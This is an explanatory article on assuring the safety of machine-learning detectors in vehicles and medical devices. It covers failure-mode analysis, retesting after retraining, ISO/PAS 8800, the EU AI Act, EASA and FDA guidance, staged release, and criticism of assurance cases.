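Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a longer argument about a YOLO network that detects stop signs on UK roads. The network must detect a sign in the right place in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m. Hawkins combines this target with limits on false detections and position errors into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

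Meeting that score doesn't guarantee the 95%. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a network that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 10%, scores exactly 0.90. Hawkins writes that the team has to justify the threshold, and a critic should examine that justification first. The 95% requirement is also weak, because a network could meet it by detecting 19 of 20 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none.

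The chosen network kept its score in artificial fog up to a level of 0.5 on the haze scale. An assessor would still need to know how many metres of visibility that level represents, and whether the result holds in real fog, since tests in artificial fog predict performance in real fog poorly.

Hawkins also assumes that another part of the safety work deals with hardware faults. Dividing a long argument this way is reasonable, but an assessor has to check that the other part exists and covers the same version of the network.

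### A failure-mode table

A failure-mode table lists what can go wrong and what the team has done about it. All figures here are illustrative:

| Cause | Effect | Test used | Result | Protection | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Misses until the weights reload | 16,641 flips in the INT8 network, on video | 0.3% critical, or 50 FIT | ECC | 1 FIT |
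| Particle strike in control logic | Blocks of wrong values, or a crash | Neutron beam | 8 FIT critical | Restart within 0.3 seconds | 4 FIT |
| Rain | Missed pedestrian | 2,000 encounters | 1 miss | None | At most 0.28% of encounters in rain |
| Low sun | Missed pedestrian | 300 encounters | 6 misses | Braking switches off, with a warning | About 0.2% of encounters in low sun |
| Reliance on zebra crossings | Misses people who cross elsewhere | Crossings removed from 1,000 clips | 9 extra misses | Retraining on more varied streets | 2 extra misses in 1,000 new clips |
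| Poster taken for a person | Car brakes for nobody | 30,000 hours of driving | No false braking | Radar has to confirm | At most 1 in 10,000 hours |

The hardware rows leave 5 FIT, which is small beside the 100 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for the whole braking function at ASIL B. The zebra-crossing row is more worrying because two extra misses in 1,000 clips is already twice the limit in the claim, although edited clips may be harder than real streets. The retraining in that row has to come before the tests in every other row because it produces a different network.

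The table lists only the failures that somebody thought of. A program that flags unfamiliar objects can catch some of the others, but not all. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task, so it can mistake a new kind of object for a familiar one if the two differ only in other features.

### What the assessment should contain

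A reader who wasn't involved in the tests should be able to tell from the written assessment exactly what the team tested and how far to trust the result. It should include:

- The exact weights, number format, compiler version and chip. A model name isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the training seed.
- The operating conditions and how often each occurs, because the overall miss rate depends on that mix.
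- The fault model and the sample size, including which memories and registers the campaign covered, because the result depends heavily on that choice.
- Results for each condition and each type of failure, as counts. "Two misses in 12,000" lets a reader calculate the uncertainty, and "99.98% reliable" doesn't.
- The monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in the product, measured in the conditions where the network does badly.
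- The uncertainty of every important figure, along with assumptions such as independence between encounters.
- Every test the team ran, including the failed ones. A network exactly at the limit passes a test at 95% confidence one time in 20. If the team tries 20 slightly different networks of this quality, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The assessment should also list the changes that make its results invalid:

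| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining, even on the same images | All tests of the network, fault injection and the monitor |
| Quantization or pruning | The same, on the converted network |
| New camera or lens | Image tests and the monitor |
| New chip or compiler | Beam tests or supplier's fault data, fault injection, and a comparison of outputs on fixed images |
| New threshold for reporting a pedestrian | Counts of misses and false braking |
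| New town or country | Shares of each condition, and tests in any new ones |
| New tracking or planning software | Tests of the whole car |

If the team stored the raw video from a test, it can repeat the test overnight by replaying the video through a retrained network, without collecting new data. But if engineers have used that video to improve the network, they need fresh recordings for the final test.

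### What the frameworks ask for in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most relevant document for a car. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI. It also covers assurance arguments, safety analysis of the training data, testing, and re-approval after retraining. After release, the manufacturer has to collect field data and keep re-evaluating the assurance argument. The document doesn't go into specific methods such as deep networks, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own tests for a CNN.

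It is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard, and ISO has marked it for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a replacement series as new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements. Later parts will cover methods such as machine learning in more detail. In June, ISO also began work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). For now, manufacturers have to work with the 2024 edition.

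The EU AI Act is law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They include risk management, suitable data, technical records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the new date depends on the use:

| Use of the network | Date or route |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
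| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Mostly through the rules for each industry |

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, but no such standard exists yet for testing accuracy or robustness. A separate proposal by the European Commission (2025) on medical devices would also amend the list in Annex I, so the rules for medical networks could change again.

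Under the amended Act's transition rule, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin may keep selling that model without a new assessment as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design triggers all the duties, so the rule matters to anyone who retrains a network. The rule avoids a sudden halt in sales, but it could also encourage a company to leave a mediocre X-ray network alone instead of improving it.

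The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is turning the Act's requirements into its own rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and the consultation was due to close in February 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September summary of its recent publications didn't list one.

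The agency also published a proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June 2026, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The agency accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Both documents are still proposals, so an applicant can use them to prepare evidence, but the wording may change.

EASA's September summary (2026) suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants. Several would also suit the pedestrian detector: What should the system not be used for? Does the evidence cover abnormal and extreme conditions? How will the operator notice that performance is getting worse? EASA also insists that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people can trust a system too much or too little.

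The FDA, the US medical regulator, addresses the problem of retraining by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

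Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray network expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided the new version keeps its sensitivity above 90% on a fresh test set at the threshold in use. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release that update without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes can still require one. Training the network to detect a new disease would be an obvious example.

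The plan sets the standard for an acceptable update before the company has a finished one it wants to sell, but it doesn't by itself make retraining safer. More guidance may follow, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### Choosing between deployment, limits and refusal

An assessor has more options than yes or no. These illustrative results would justify each:

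| Decision | Result that would justify it |
| --- | --- |
| Deploy | The upper limit on misses is below 0.1%, false braking is within its own limit, and no open doubt could reverse either result |
| Restrict the conditions | The detector meets the limit except in low sun, and the car recognizes low sun reliably |
| Require a second channel | The detector misses 60 of 12,000 pedestrians, and radar finds 59 of those 60 |
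| Require a human | A clinic's monitor flags 10% of X-rays, which contain most of the errors, and radiologists have time to read them |
| Stage the release | The tests meet every limit, but they all come from four towns |
| Refuse | The misses exceed the limit, and no restriction or second channel brings them below it |

The radar result counts as evidence because the team measured it on the pedestrians the detector had missed. Radar that finds 98% of all pedestrians might find a much smaller share of the ones the detector misses. Both sensors missed the pedestrian in one of 12,000 encounters, which puts the upper limit on the joint miss rate at about 0.04% with 95% confidence.

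A human is a good second channel only when there is enough time. A radiologist can take several minutes over a doubtful X-ray, but a driver who has stopped paying attention may have less than two seconds.

The decision also depends on how the network will be used. In a car with an attentive driver, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 could prevent many collisions, so rejecting it could also lead to injuries. The same detector should not be deployed in a driverless car with no other sensor. If a pedestrian steps into each car's path once every ten hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have 1,000 such encounters daily and miss one person a day on average.

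### Releasing in stages and watching afterwards

A cautious release starts in shadow mode, where the software determines when it would brake but can't operate the brakes. The manufacturer then lets the software brake in a small number of cars, after writing down a rule for when to halt the release.

Suppose it starts with 1,000 privately owned cars that each drive an hour a day. In 30 days they meet about 3,000 pedestrians in their path. The rule is to halt the release at the fourth miss:

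| True miss rate | Expected misses in 30 days | Chance of a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 3 | 35% |
| 0.3% | 9 | 98% |

The rule almost always catches a detector that is three times worse than the limit and rarely stops a good one. It often misses a detector that is only slightly above the limit, and catching one reliably requires more cars or more months.

All of this depends on the manufacturer finding out when the system misses a pedestrian. In most cases, the driver will brake and nobody will file a report. The cars therefore have to save the raw video when a driver brakes hard with no pedestrian detected, or when radar and camera disagree. Staff also need to check a random sample of ordinary driving, because a pedestrian missed by both the driver and the sensors triggers no recording.

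Monitoring has to continue after the last stage because clothing, vehicles and street layouts change. According to the National Academies, such open environments require a permanent cycle of detecting new things, collecting data and retraining. Each retraining produces a new network, so the team has to return to the list of tests to repeat.

### Do assurance cases find faults or justify decisions?

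The best-known evidence against assurance cases comes from a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after a fuel leak, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been a chance to find the danger but had missed it, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. He proposed renaming such documents "risk cases".

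Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more generally in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to find it. She wants analysts to search for ways the system could be unsafe. Commercial pressure makes the bias worse, since a team usually writes the final version of a safety case when the product is nearly finished and a launch date is set.

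Supporters reply that writing down each claim exposes missing evidence, and that a bad case is at least open to criticism. Hawkins's stop-sign example supports both sides. The training data came from about 52,000 German images. Checking them against written requirements revealed signs that don't apply on UK roads and a shortage of images in heavy rain, both of which the team could correct. Another requirement was that the images represent the car's own camera, but they came from a different one. The justification for using them is that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. That may well be true, but a short test with the car's camera would be better evidence.

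The example is an illustration, so it can't show how often real safety cases find faults. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not that the aircraft would have been safer without one. Leveson's objection is strongest against a case that the developers write alone, after the tests. It is weaker if the team sets the limits before testing and pays independent engineers, who have the authority to delay the release, to look for defeaters.

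An assessor can check which kind of case it is by asking what the team changed because of it. In the pedestrian example, the team would answer that it excluded low sun and retrained on streets without zebra crossings. If a team has worked on a case for two years and can't name one such change, it was probably defending a decision it had already made.
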